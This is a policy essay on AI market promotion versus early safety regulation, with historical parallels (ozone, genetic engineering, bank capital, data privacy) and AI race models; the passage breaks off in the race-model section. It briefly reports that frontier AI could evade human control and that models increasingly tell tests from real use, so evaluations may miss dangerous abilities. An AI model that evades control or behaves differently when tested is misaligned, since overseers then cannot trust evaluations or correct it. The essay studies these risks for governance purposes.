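# Promoting AI markets or regulating safety early: the trade-off and its effect on international cooperation

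## The choice between promoting AI markets and regulating early

Governments that want the benefits of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) also have to decide when to write safety rules for it. Under a market-led approach, a government first promotes investment, adoption and exports. For safety, it relies on existing laws and on voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law enforces. Under early safety regulation, a government places binding duties on developers before there is clear evidence of the harms those duties address. The United States is the usual example of the first approach, and the European Union of the second. The choice affects companies and users at home, and it also matters abroad because a government can only offer other countries what it is able and willing to do itself.

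### Frontier AI and who makes it

Most of the dispute concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. General-purpose models can write text, produce computer code, answer scientific questions and do many other tasks. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "frontier AI" for highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control. The definition includes models whose dangers are unproven because developers cannot reliably predict which abilities a new model will have. A rule limited to proven dangers would apply only after a dangerous model had been built. Anderljung and colleagues exclude specialised systems, such as a program that searches for toxic molecules, because more targeted laws can deal with them. They acknowledge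 that their definition is too loose for a statute, and suggest the amount of computing power used in training as a first rough marker.

Private companies produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. The United States accounted for 59 notable models and China for 35. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one in quality by only 2.7% in March 2026. The American and Chinese governments therefore have direct authority over most of the major developers, and the fear of losing to China influences American decisions about safety rules.

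AI companies know far more about their models than any government does. For several of the largest systems, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, the size of the datasets or the length of training. Developers also know which safety problems came up during development, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit. Outsiders can't easily repeat the work because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A government that wants this information has to ask for it, pay for it or require it by law.

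### What governments do

The simplest way for a government to promote AI is to fund it, but US public funding has been fairly small. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) puts US government contracts and grants for AI at about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, while private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 alone. Governments also build or back computing facilities. Europe and Central Asia had 3 state-backed AI supercomputers in 2018 and 44 in 2025.

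A government can also help its companies sell abroad. In July 2025 President Trump's order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) set up a programme to export complete packages of American AI, from chips and data centres to models and applications. Selected packages can get loans, loan guarantees and political risk insurance. Trump also told officials to analyse foreign regulations that may make American products less competitive, which could include other countries' safety rules.

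Preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides the laws of US states, promotes a market by removing rules. State legislatures passed a record number of AI-related bills in 2025, and in December Trump issued an order against state AI laws. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that AI companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" and that 50 different state regimes make compliance harder, especially for start-ups. The order's methods are mostly indirect. A task force under the Attorney General challenges state laws in court, states with "onerous" AI laws lose access to some federal broadband money, and two presidential advisers draft a bill for Congress.

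Safety regulations differ greatly in how much they demand of developers. Disclosure rules are among the least demanding. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Pre-deployment testing, or checking a model for dangerous abilities before its release, is more demanding. Anderljung and colleagues wanted outside experts to take part and the results to determine whether a company may release the model freely, with safeguards, or not at all. Under licensing, a developer needs a regulator's permission to release a model, and perhaps to train it.

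Liability, by contrast, leaves developers free to act and makes them pay for damage afterwards, so nobody has to foresee the harm. But many AI harms fall on people who never bought the product, and Bengio and colleagues note that legal responsibility for those harms remains unclear. That weakens the incentive to be careful, and competition weakens it further because a company that delays a release for more tests may lose customers to a less cautious rival.

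A government doesn't have to choose between promoting AI markets and regulating early. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes policies that restrict an activity from policies that enable one, and criticizes AI debates for splitting into two camps and hiding the actual trade-offs. Recent American bills support this criticism. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives drafted a bill that would preempt, or override, state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Three months later Senate negotiators combined preemption with a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington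 block unsafe models*, 2026). Preemption can therefore remove rules, or replace 50 sets of rules with one that is stricter in places.

Export promotion can carry safety conditions too. Officials in the American programme are meant to facilitate deals that meet US-approved security requirements, according to *Promoting the Stack*, an explainer from the AI policy think tank IAPS. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, go further and treat safety as a condition of lasting innovation. Their best example is M-PESA, a Kenyan mobile payment service whose strong security reassured users and helped it spread. This case shows that safety can sometimes help a market grow, but a single payment service is weak evidence of how a testing duty would affect a frontier AI developer.

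The remaining difference between the approaches is, roughly, the burden of proof. In a market-led system, someone has to show harm before a new duty applies, whereas early regulation imposes the duty while the evidence is still incomplete.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, a society can still steer it but doesn't know enough about the harm to justify doing so. Later the harm is plain, but by then "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

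The motor car illustrates both halves. In Britain in 1905, people's main complaint about cars was dust. Commercial Motor's *Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts* listed it as the chief cause of bad feeling, and in May 1906 a member of parliament asked a minister what he would do about the dust bothering farmers in Cheshire, according to Hansard (1906), the record of parliamentary debates. This shows the information half, because a government eager to regulate early would have regulated dust, and exhaust fumes turned out to be the bigger problem. The car also shows the power half, because by the time this was clear, manufacturers, drivers and whole towns depended on it, and any rule had to overcome their resistance.

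Regulation of car pollution did eventually catch up. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of such cases, treats the dilemma as real but less severe than its starkest wording suggests. Regulators cope fairly well when a new technology does familiar kinds of damage, such as pollution from smoke or chemicals, because they already understand how the harm occurs. They struggle when the mechanism of harm is new, when the damage depends on how people respond, or when the technology is a broad and loosely defined capability, a description that fits general-purpose AI rather well.

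According to the article, late control of pollution counts as a success only if the delay causes no sudden collapse or irreversible change. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether the same condition holds. Waiting to learn from the first serious accident makes sense only to people who expect it to be recoverable.

Collingridge thought control was possible. Genus and Stirling list several of his remedies, including keeping a range of technical options open, making decisions that people can later correct, and preferring technologies that tolerate error. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies the point to AI, arguing that human decisions and institutions create the dilemma, so governments can ease it with rules that adapt to new evidence.

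Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for AI. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Waiting doesn't guarantee that data, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testing can miss a dangerous ability. Some rules, however, produce evidence. Requiring developers to report incidents lets governments learn what is going wrong, and presumably costs developers much less than requiring a licence would.

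### A ladder of international cooperation

International cooperation on AI safety ranges from a joint scientific report to a treaty with inspections, with each successive form requiring more of a state domestically. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, calls the international response so far fragmented and overwhelmingly non-binding.

1. Shared evidence. Governments try to agree on what the science shows. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*; the countries it lists include China but not the United States. This asks little of a state beyond competent scientists and a willingness to let them take part. The report makes no policy recommendations, which probably makes joining easier.
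2. Joint testing. Governments examine the same models, or compare their methods. Each needs an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, whatever its current name. The institute needs skilled staff and access to models before release, which it can get by agreement with the companies or by law.
3. Common standards. Governments settle on the same tests, danger thresholds or reporting forms. Each then has to get its own companies to follow them, through legislation, purchasing conditions or persuasion.
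4. Binding limits. Governments promise that no developer under their authority will do certain things, such as build a system that nobody can control. Chesterman sees the absence of such red lines as the central gap in global AI governance. A government can't credibly make this promise unless its own law allows it to stop a company.
5. Verification. Each government can check that the others are keeping the agreement. It has to accept that outsiders will learn something about its data centres, chips or models, and it has to be able to make private companies open up.

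Proposals for AI institutions often borrow from existing ones. They use the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a model for sharing evidence, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites, as a model for verification. Chesterman objects that such designs mean little unless they address who holds power. States control markets and strategic supplies, but a handful of companies decide what to build, how quickly and with what safeguards. A government with no legal hold over those companies can still share evidence and may persuade them to accept voluntary tests, but it probably could not hold them to a binding limit.

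States don't have to take the steps toward cooperation in order. McGurk and Singer (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked for research that rivals could share without advancing dangerous capabilities, leaking sensitive information or giving the other side a chance to do harm. They judged verification mechanisms and shared protocols to be suitable areas. The United States and China could therefore study how to verify compliance with an agreement well before they reach one.

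### Three claims to test

One claim is that market-led policy slows international coordination on safety. The strong version is that it makes a government less able to cooperate as well as less willing. A government with no domestic safety requirements has no limits of its own to offer in exchange for limits elsewhere, and no regulator to apply a common standard. It also has a commercial reason to treat foreign safety rules as barriers. Other governments then weaken their own safeguards for fear of losing ground, creating a race to the bottom. Evidence against the claim would include a government joining binding or verified agreements while keeping a market-led policy, or talks going just as badly among governments with strict rules. Rivalry between states could also produce both the market-led policy and the failed talks, in which case changing the policy would not achieve much.

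Another claim is that early or strict rules hinder innovation. Few dispute that compliance costs money, but the stronger claim is that premature rules freeze mistaken assumptions into law, protect large incumbents from small challengers, and push development into more permissive countries. Carvão and colleagues set out these arguments, along with the economist George Stigler's argument that regulation often ends up serving the firms it is supposed to restrain. Part of the loss would go unmeasured, because no statistic covers products that were never built. The claim would be weakened if comparable companies invested, hired and released as much under early rules as without them, or if the rules increased adoption because customers trusted the products more. A fall in a single measure wouldn't prove the claim, since a rule might reduce the number of new firms without much changing the number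 of useful new products.

The last claim is that experience with earlier technologies shows when a government should step in. This is useful only if there was some sign that the time had come, perhaps a first serious accident or a clear account of how the harm arises, and officials could recognize it at the time. Governments could then write the sign into law as an if-then rule, a duty that applies only once a model crosses a stated threshold of capability or risk. The claim fails if the right moment is visible only in hindsight, or if early and late action worked about equally often. *Social Control of Technological Risks* suggests that the successes may have depended more on the kind of risk and the number of facilities that produce it than on when the rules were made.

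## When earlier technologies were regulated, and what followed abroad (1974–2006)

People who want binding AI rules often point to medicines. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* cites thalidomide, a drug that left more than 10,000 babies with severe physical abnormalities, after which the US Congress required rigorous trials of new drugs. This supports regulation, but Congress acted only after the harm, and its remedy was domestic. Governments deciding about AI need to know whether other countries follow, ignore or fight a country that acts before the harm is clear. Ozone-depleting chemicals, genetic engineering, bank capital and the internet are more useful cases here, because in each one a government chose its policy at an identifiable moment and then had to deal with others that had chosen differently.

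### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable, non-toxic gases that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that these gases drift into the stratosphere, break up there and release chlorine. The chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy a great many molecules of ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet rays that cause skin cancer. At the time this was only a theory, and nobody had measured any loss of ozone.

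DuPont, which had nearly a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity, urged Congress and regulators to wait two or three years while the industry paid for research, according to *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe's (1997) study of the company's strategy. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. It also warned about the cost of regulation. One spokesman said that industries tied to CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed over 200,000 people.

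Some buyers of CFCs and some states acted before the federal government did. By its own account, SC Johnson, a maker of household sprays, removed CFC propellants from all its production lines in June 1975. Oregon banned the propellants, and New York required warning labels. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's press release *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978), emissions from aerosols fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977. The decline was therefore well under way when three federal agencies adopted a ban in March 1978. The ban covered "non-essential" uses such as deodorants and hair sprays, and exempted some medical inhalers, insecticides and aircraft maintenance sprays. According to a rule in the Federal Register (1993), aerosols had made up over half of American CFC consumption in the mid-1970s,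 and the ban cut that use by about 95%.

American producers lost business as a result. European governments rejected the ban, so firms such as Britain's ICI went on selling CFCs for spray cans. Maxwell and Briscoe put the American loss at an estimated 20% of the global market, and overcapacity kept real prices flat for more than a decade. DuPont also didn't have time to bring a less damaging propellant to market. This is decent evidence that acting early and alone does some harm to a country's own companies, though consumers caused part of the damage.

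The evidence then got weaker. In 1982 and 1983, the US National Academy of Sciences put likely ozone loss at 2–4%, down from earlier estimates of 10–15%. The Reagan administration was reluctant to introduce new rules, and DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes because customers wouldn't pay more for them while CFCs were available. A government that had waited nine years for better science would have had less reason to act than at the start.

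International talks were going badly too. *The Battle of Montreal* (Militello, 2019) describes each side as trying to turn its domestic policy into a treaty. The United States, Canada, Switzerland and three Nordic countries wanted cuts in aerosol use, which American firms had already made. The European Community offered a cap on new production capacity, which would have frozen market shares without reducing emissions much. In March 1985 governments settled for a framework convention in Vienna that named no chemicals to control.

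Later that year British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen about 40% since the 1960s. EPA officials began saying publicly that only an immediate 85% cut in CFC production would stop chlorine from accumulating. In September 1986 an alliance of about 500 American producers and users accepted international controls, and DuPont announced immediately afterwards that it had changed its position too.

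Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, credits American industry with responding pragmatically to a growing scientific consensus. Benedick was the chief US negotiator and may be inclined to favor an account in which science persuades people. Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on money. The main CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s, while substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and were hard for smaller rivals to make. But nobody would buy the substitutes unless governments restricted the cheaper CFCs. A treaty would also bind DuPont's European competitors, and it looked milder than the domestic rules the company expected without one. The economic account seems stronger, since DuPont still maintained in 1987 that CFC emissions posed no imminent hazard.

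The threat of domestic rules also mattered inside the US government. Congress had authorised the EPA in the 1977 Clean Air Act amendments to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to damage the stratosphere and endanger health, without requiring proof. When several departments attacked the draft treaty in 1987, the State Department replied, according to Militello, that without a treaty the EPA would have to regulate American firms alone. Reagan, who generally disliked environmental regulation, sided with the negotiators.

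In September 1987 the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol. They promised to halve production and imports of certain CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). Benedick concedes that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful ozone depletion over the middle latitudes, and that most scientists still regarded the Antarctic ozone hole as an anomaly.

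The treaty's trade measures made it costly to stay out, because each country that joined shrank the market open to non-members. The original text of *Article 4*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme, required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty's entry into force. Members then had to list products containing those chemicals and, unless they objected to the list, ban imports of these too. They also had to consider banning goods made with CFCs and to discourage exports of CFC technology to non-members. A non-member could avoid the import bans by showing that it fully complied with the same limits.

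In March 1988, after the Montreal Protocol had been signed, an international panel found that ozone had already declined over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reports that DuPont then called for a total phase-out of CFCs, three weeks after its chairman had refused to stop producing them. The negotiators had planned for new evidence by building regular expert reviews into the treaty, and members later extended the list of controlled chemicals from 8 to more than 90. In 1990 they agreed on a full phase-out by 2000 and a fund to help developing countries pay for it.

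Substitutes came sooner and cost less than governments had expected, though DuPont, the leading producer, did not get all the business. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning, or to processes that needed no cleaning, and this destroyed the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC trade. In this case the rule encouraged innovation in places DuPont had not foreseen.

AI lacks most of what made this work. A refrigerator works equally well with a different gas, but the abilities that make a frontier model dangerous are often the ones customers pay for. DuPont was giving up a mature business with thin margins and expected to lead the market that replaced it, while frontier AI developers would be limiting their main product while its market is still growing. Customs officers can stop a shipment of gas but not a model copied over a network, although the chips that run it are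 physical goods from a few makers. Some people also think leadership in AI could decide a war, which was not a concern with CFCs in 1987.

### Genetic engineering and modified crops

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg at Stanford planned an early experiment with a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. In 1971 the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object that the genes might end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg held off on the experiment, and in July 1974 he and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to suspend certain experiments. Researchers universally observed this voluntary moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

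About 150 scientists from several countries met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume recombinant DNA research under safeguards. Only four or five raised their hands against the final statement (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). The day after the conference ended, a committee of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted the statement as interim rules. Donald Fredrickson, who became NIH director that summer, issued the agency's guidelines in June 1976.

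The participants had almost no evidence about the danger, and Fredrickson points out that it would have to come from the same experiments they restricted as potentially hazardous. They therefore matched precautions to the assumed hazard. Under the NIH guidelines, the lowest level of physical containment meant ordinary good laboratory practice, and the highest required airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out. For some experiments, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria, about one in 100 million of which would survive outside the laboratory. This is close to an if-then rule, except that the scientists had to guess the thresholds.

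The guidelines were never law, but NIH funded most of the research and could withdraw the money from anyone who broke them. Other federal agencies adopted them for their own grants, and most companies complied voluntarily, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress (Johnson, 1982). Members of Congress introduced a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978, some of which would have required licences or imposed a moratorium, but none passed. Cities such as Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on their own rules, and some advocates wanted a federal law to override local rules. Fredrickson feared a "Balkanization" of research, and the Trump administration makes much the same complaint about state AI laws.

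Rules made this early turned out to be too strict. Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, admits that they needed revision within six months. The biologists who drafted them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew how unlikely the standard laboratory strain was to cause an epidemic. NIH had also set no procedure for changing the rules, partly because it feared that rigid procedures like those of the regulatory agencies would slow revision. Disputes over how to revise the guidelines then left them almost unchanged for two and a half years. After the revision took effect in January 1979, officials relaxed the rules quickly, lowering containment for much of the work with the standard strain in 1980 and exempting it in 1981. About 80% of all studies used that strain. A proposal to make the guidelines voluntary failed, and in 1982 the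 committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory at institutions with NIH funding.

Both sides of the innovation argument can use this history. The rules delayed useful experiments because of a danger that proved minimal, and the long fight over how to revise them probably made the delay worse. But Berg later thought that the early caution had reassured the public and helped the field succeed, which is plausible but hard to check.

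Europe regulated genetic modification differently from the United States. In the 1970s, British officials started with minimum rules that experts developed case by case, while the Americans wrote a long code. In 1990 the European Community adopted directives on laboratory use and on the release of modified organisms, which every member state had to put into national law. The United States mostly relied on existing agencies and product laws. These differences were tolerable while the organisms stayed in laboratories, but they became a trade problem once American farmers grew modified crops for export. From 1998 the Community stopped approving new modified crops, and several member states banned products it had already approved.

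Governments were then negotiating a treaty on trade in living modified organisms. In the summer of 1998, Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, the United States and Uruguay formed the "Miami Group", which resisted strict import controls. According to *The Biosafety Protocol* (2000), no basic issue had been settled when delegates arrived in Cartagena, Colombia, the next year, and the talks broke down. Delegates from five blocs, listed in IISD's history of the negotiations, needed three more rounds of informal consultations and a final week in Montreal to agree on the Cartagena Protocol in January 2000. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* describes the protocol's main procedure, "advance informed agreement", in which an importing country gets information about an organism and decides whether to accept it before the first shipment. The protocol also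 endorses a precautionary approach. The United States helped shape it but could not join because it had never joined the parent convention.

In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina took the European Community to the World Trade Organization (WTO) after consultations failed (Wüger 2006, *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report*). According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the Americans complained that Europe's halt had encouraged some developing countries to restrict trade and research. The Europeans replied that they had a right to assess risks carefully before allowing a product onto the market.

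The panel ruled against Europe in September 2006. Its report was then the longest in WTO history (Bodansky and Lester 2007, *European Communities—Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*). The panel found that the Community had unduly delayed approvals and, according to the WTO's summary (2006), that the national bans were not based on proper risk assessments. It did not decide whether the crops were safe. The complainants had never challenged the European approval law itself, according to *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations*, a reading of the interim report by the Oakland Institute, an advocacy group. Europe could therefore keep a strict system if it ran it properly, and the American victory did not produce a common standard.

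Asilomar is a poor guide to pausing AI. Geneticists depended on public grants, and the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* notes that the technique had no practical application yet, so they lost little by stopping for a few months. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) shows that entrepreneurs were already interested, but no company had a product to lose. Frontier AI developers are private companies with customers. Biologists could also test one standard strain thoroughly and then relax their precautions, whereas each new AI model may have abilities the last one lacked. The dispute over genetically modified crops is a closer parallel, because the governments of two large markets demanded different standards of evidence and pressed other countries to side with them. However, a country can protect itself from a crop by refusing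 shipments, and refusing imports gives little protection from a dangerous AI model running in a data centre abroad.

### Bank capital

A bank's capital is, roughly, the part of its funding that belongs to its owners and absorbs losses before depositors lose money. In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not keep up payments on its foreign debt, and it became clear that large American banks had lent heavily to Latin America while holding little capital. The Reagan administration asked Congress for more money for the International Monetary Fund. Congress agreed, but in the International Lending Supervision Act of November 1983 it also told regulators to set minimum capital levels. By the definitions used for AI, this was late regulation because the danger was already evident, although nobody knew what the right minimum was.

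American banks objected that they would lose business to foreign rivals, especially Japanese banks with less capital. If shareholders expect a return of 15% and depositors accept 5%, a bank that funds 6% of its loans with capital pays an average of 5.6% for its money, while a bank with 3% capital pays 5.3%. That gap of 0.3 percentage points is enough to win a large corporate loan. Congress had anticipated the complaint, and the same law required the Federal Reserve's chairman and the Treasury secretary to encourage other major banking countries to strengthen their banks' capital.

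Progress was slow until January 1987, when American regulators and the Bank of England published a joint proposal for measuring capital against risk. They supervised banking in New York and London, where every large international bank wanted to do business. Other countries had reason to fear that the two would apply their standard to foreign banks there before anyone else could influence it. In July 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from rich countries, agreed on a common rule. By the end of 1992 international banks had to hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, with each asset weighted for risk. Ordinary company loans counted in full, so $100 million of them required $8 million of capital. The same amount of home mortgages counted for half and required $4 million. Japan obtained a concession that let its banks count part of their unrealised gains on shares as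 capital.

Well over 100 countries eventually adopted the Basel accord, although it is not a treaty and the committee cannot punish anyone. National regulators enforced it under their own laws. A strict domestic rule had given American officials and banks a reason to want equal rules abroad, much as the aerosol ban and the threat of further regulation did for DuPont.

The Basel precedent is only partly encouraging for AI. Bank supervisors had been meeting in Basel since the mid-1970s and could already inspect the books of every bank concerned. Accountants can measure capital, though they argue about the details, but there is no comparable measure of how dangerous an AI model is. The countries involved were also mostly allies. Finally, mistakes in a shared standard affect everyone who adopts it. The Basel weights gave banks everywhere a reason to move towards assets that were riskier than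 the rule assumed.

### The internet and personal data

Europe and the United States made their basic choices about online commerce before there was much of it. In October 1995 the European Union adopted a data protection directive, which gave people rights over information about them and required national authorities to enforce those rights. The directive grew more out of two decades of concern about computer databases than out of experience with the web. Article 25 allowed companies to send personal data to a non-member country only if that country protected it adequately.

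The Clinton administration published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* in July 1997. Its first principle was that "the private sector should lead", and governments were to avoid undue restrictions and keep any necessary laws simple and predictable. For privacy, the administration preferred industry codes but warned that it might reconsider if those codes failed. American internet companies welcomed this and offered privacy policies and seals of approval in place of a general law.

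This market-led policy produced some international cooperation. In May 1998 WTO members agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, as the American framework had called for, and they kept renewing the agreement for decades. But such an agreement is easy to keep, because each government only has to refrain from introducing a tax it does not yet collect, which requires no regulator or inspections.

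Personal data was a harder case. When the European Union's data protection directive took effect in October 1998, American companies risked having European authorities block data transfers they relied on every day. After two years of talks, the United States and the EU agreed on "Safe Harbor", under which a company could publicly promise to follow a set of privacy principles and the US Federal Trade Commission could punish it for deception if it broke them. This made a voluntary commitment nearly a legal duty, without a general American privacy law.

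The European Court of Justice struck down the US-EU Safe Harbor agreement in 2015, largely because of American surveillance powers, and struck down its successor in 2020. The European Commission approved a third arrangement in 2023. Each deal kept data moving, but none removed the underlying difference between European and American privacy law. Canada and Argentina instead passed privacy laws that the Commission recognised as adequate, an early instance of the Brussels effect, in which a large market's rules spread without a treaty.

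Europe had this influence because American companies already had European customers and did not want to lose them. An AI law can influence companies that sell models in Europe in the same way. It works less well against dangers that arise during development or from a model that a company keeps for itself, because withdrawing from the European market would not protect Europeans from an accident elsewhere. Privacy violations also tend to cause harm that courts can at least partly put right, so Europe and America could tolerate disagreeing for twenty years.

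### What the cases have in common

| Case | First domestic rule | Evidence at the time | What industry did | What followed abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | US ban on most aerosol uses, 1978 | A theory, with no measured loss | DuPont asked for delay, lost market share, then backed global limits in 1986 | Montreal Protocol, 1987, with trade measures against non-members |
| Genetic engineering | NIH interim rules, 1975, and guidelines, 1976 | Conjecture about possible hazards | Most companies complied voluntarily | Separate European rules; Cartagena Protocol, 2000, without the US; WTO ruling, 2006 |
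| Bank capital | US law, 1983 | A debt crisis had exposed large banks | American banks complained about foreign rivals | US–UK accord, 1987; Basel accord, 1988 |
| Internet | EU data protection directive, 1995; US market-led framework, 1997 | Little experience of online commerce | American companies favoured self-regulation | Promise not to tax transmissions, 1998; a series of fragile data transfer deals |

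Timing alone does not explain how these cases turned out. The United States acted on a theoretical risk with both CFCs and recombinant DNA, but action on CFCs led to a strong treaty, while action on recombinant DNA eventually led to a trade war. It regulated bank capital only after a crisis and still reached an agreement within five years. The cases share no sign by which officials could have recognised when to step in, which counts against the hope that history contains one.

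The interests of the regulated companies explain more. American chemical firms and banks faced domestic rules, or expected to, so they gained if foreign competitors faced the same limits. Their government could also offer inducements and make threats. Substitutes for CFCs were within reach, and access to treaty members' markets or to the financial markets of New York and London could depend on compliance. American crop exporters, by contrast, faced few restrictions at home and lost money whenever another country introduced some, so their government fought foreign rules.

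Early rules that differ between countries can also become hard to change. By the time Europe and America argued over crops and data, each had agencies, laws and companies adapted to its own system, and switching would have been expensive. Something similar nearly happened with CFCs, when each side proposed a treaty that suited its own producers. The discovery of the ozone hole and DuPont's change of position ended the impasse, but negotiators could not have counted on either.

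This evidence gives some support to the claim that market-led policy slows cooperation on safety, but the Montreal Protocol qualifies it. Reagan's government signed the protocol despite its hostility to regulation, but it was working under a 1977 law that made unilateral American rules likely if the talks failed. Not having such a law would probably have harmed cooperation more than the government's general enthusiasm for markets did.

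These four cases can't establish a general rule, especially since they were picked because something notable happened abroad afterwards. They leave out technologies that governments regulated early without any foreign reaction, and others that governments left alone without regret. Each outcome also had its own causes, such as the small number of CFC producers or the pull of two financial centres. A different four technologies could easily show a different pattern.

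## Models of racing, waiting and regulating first (2013–2026)

Chemicals, crops, banks and online data differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate the effect of when each was regulated. In a mathematical model, an economist can change one thing, such as the number of competitors, and hold the rest fixed, but the result depends on the economist's assumptions, often chosen to keep the algebra manageable. Models of AI races are therefore more useful for showing which assumptions lead to which policy than for predicting what governments will do.

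### Racing to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a random capability, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", so a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

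Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, and that capabilities range evenly from 0 to some maximum, µ. A large µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. If a team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth its safety level times its enmity. But the team also runs a higher risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one case in n if there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance when

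safety = µ / (enmity × n),

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1.

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If two teams have an enmity of only 0.5, both take full precautions and the risk disappears. In this simple race to the bottom, each team cuts its precautions slightly because the others do, even though none wants a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging teams, and steering research towards methods in which skipping precautions gives little advantage.

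They also found that information generally makes the race more dangerous. With two hostile teams and µ = 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both, because a leader that sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay ahead. But when enmity and µ are both low, full openness can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams reduces the risk, since a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

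This complicates international cooperation, which usually starts with sharing information. But the dangerous information in this model is about who is ahead. The model leaves out evidence of how harmful the technology is, which governments share in the *International AI Safety Report*. Armstrong and colleagues also admit that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a race to the bottom between countries more directly. Each country values its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, and safety work slows capability growth, so both countries cut safety work to the minimum. But the formula leaves out the damage from an accident, so a country would cut safety work to the minimum even without a rival. The 2013 model is more informative because its teams take risks even though they fear a disaster.

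### When regulating a race helps or harms

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) added a crude regulator. Its race lasts many rounds. In each round, a safe player takes precautions that reduce its payoff and moves at normal speed. An unsafe player skips them and moves faster, for example 1.5 times as fast, but may lose all its winnings in a setback. A monitor may also catch the unsafe player in any round, and the player then earns nothing for that round. Some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then copy their opponent's last move. Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players who tend to imitate whichever strategy earns more, so unsafe play can spread without anyone planning it.

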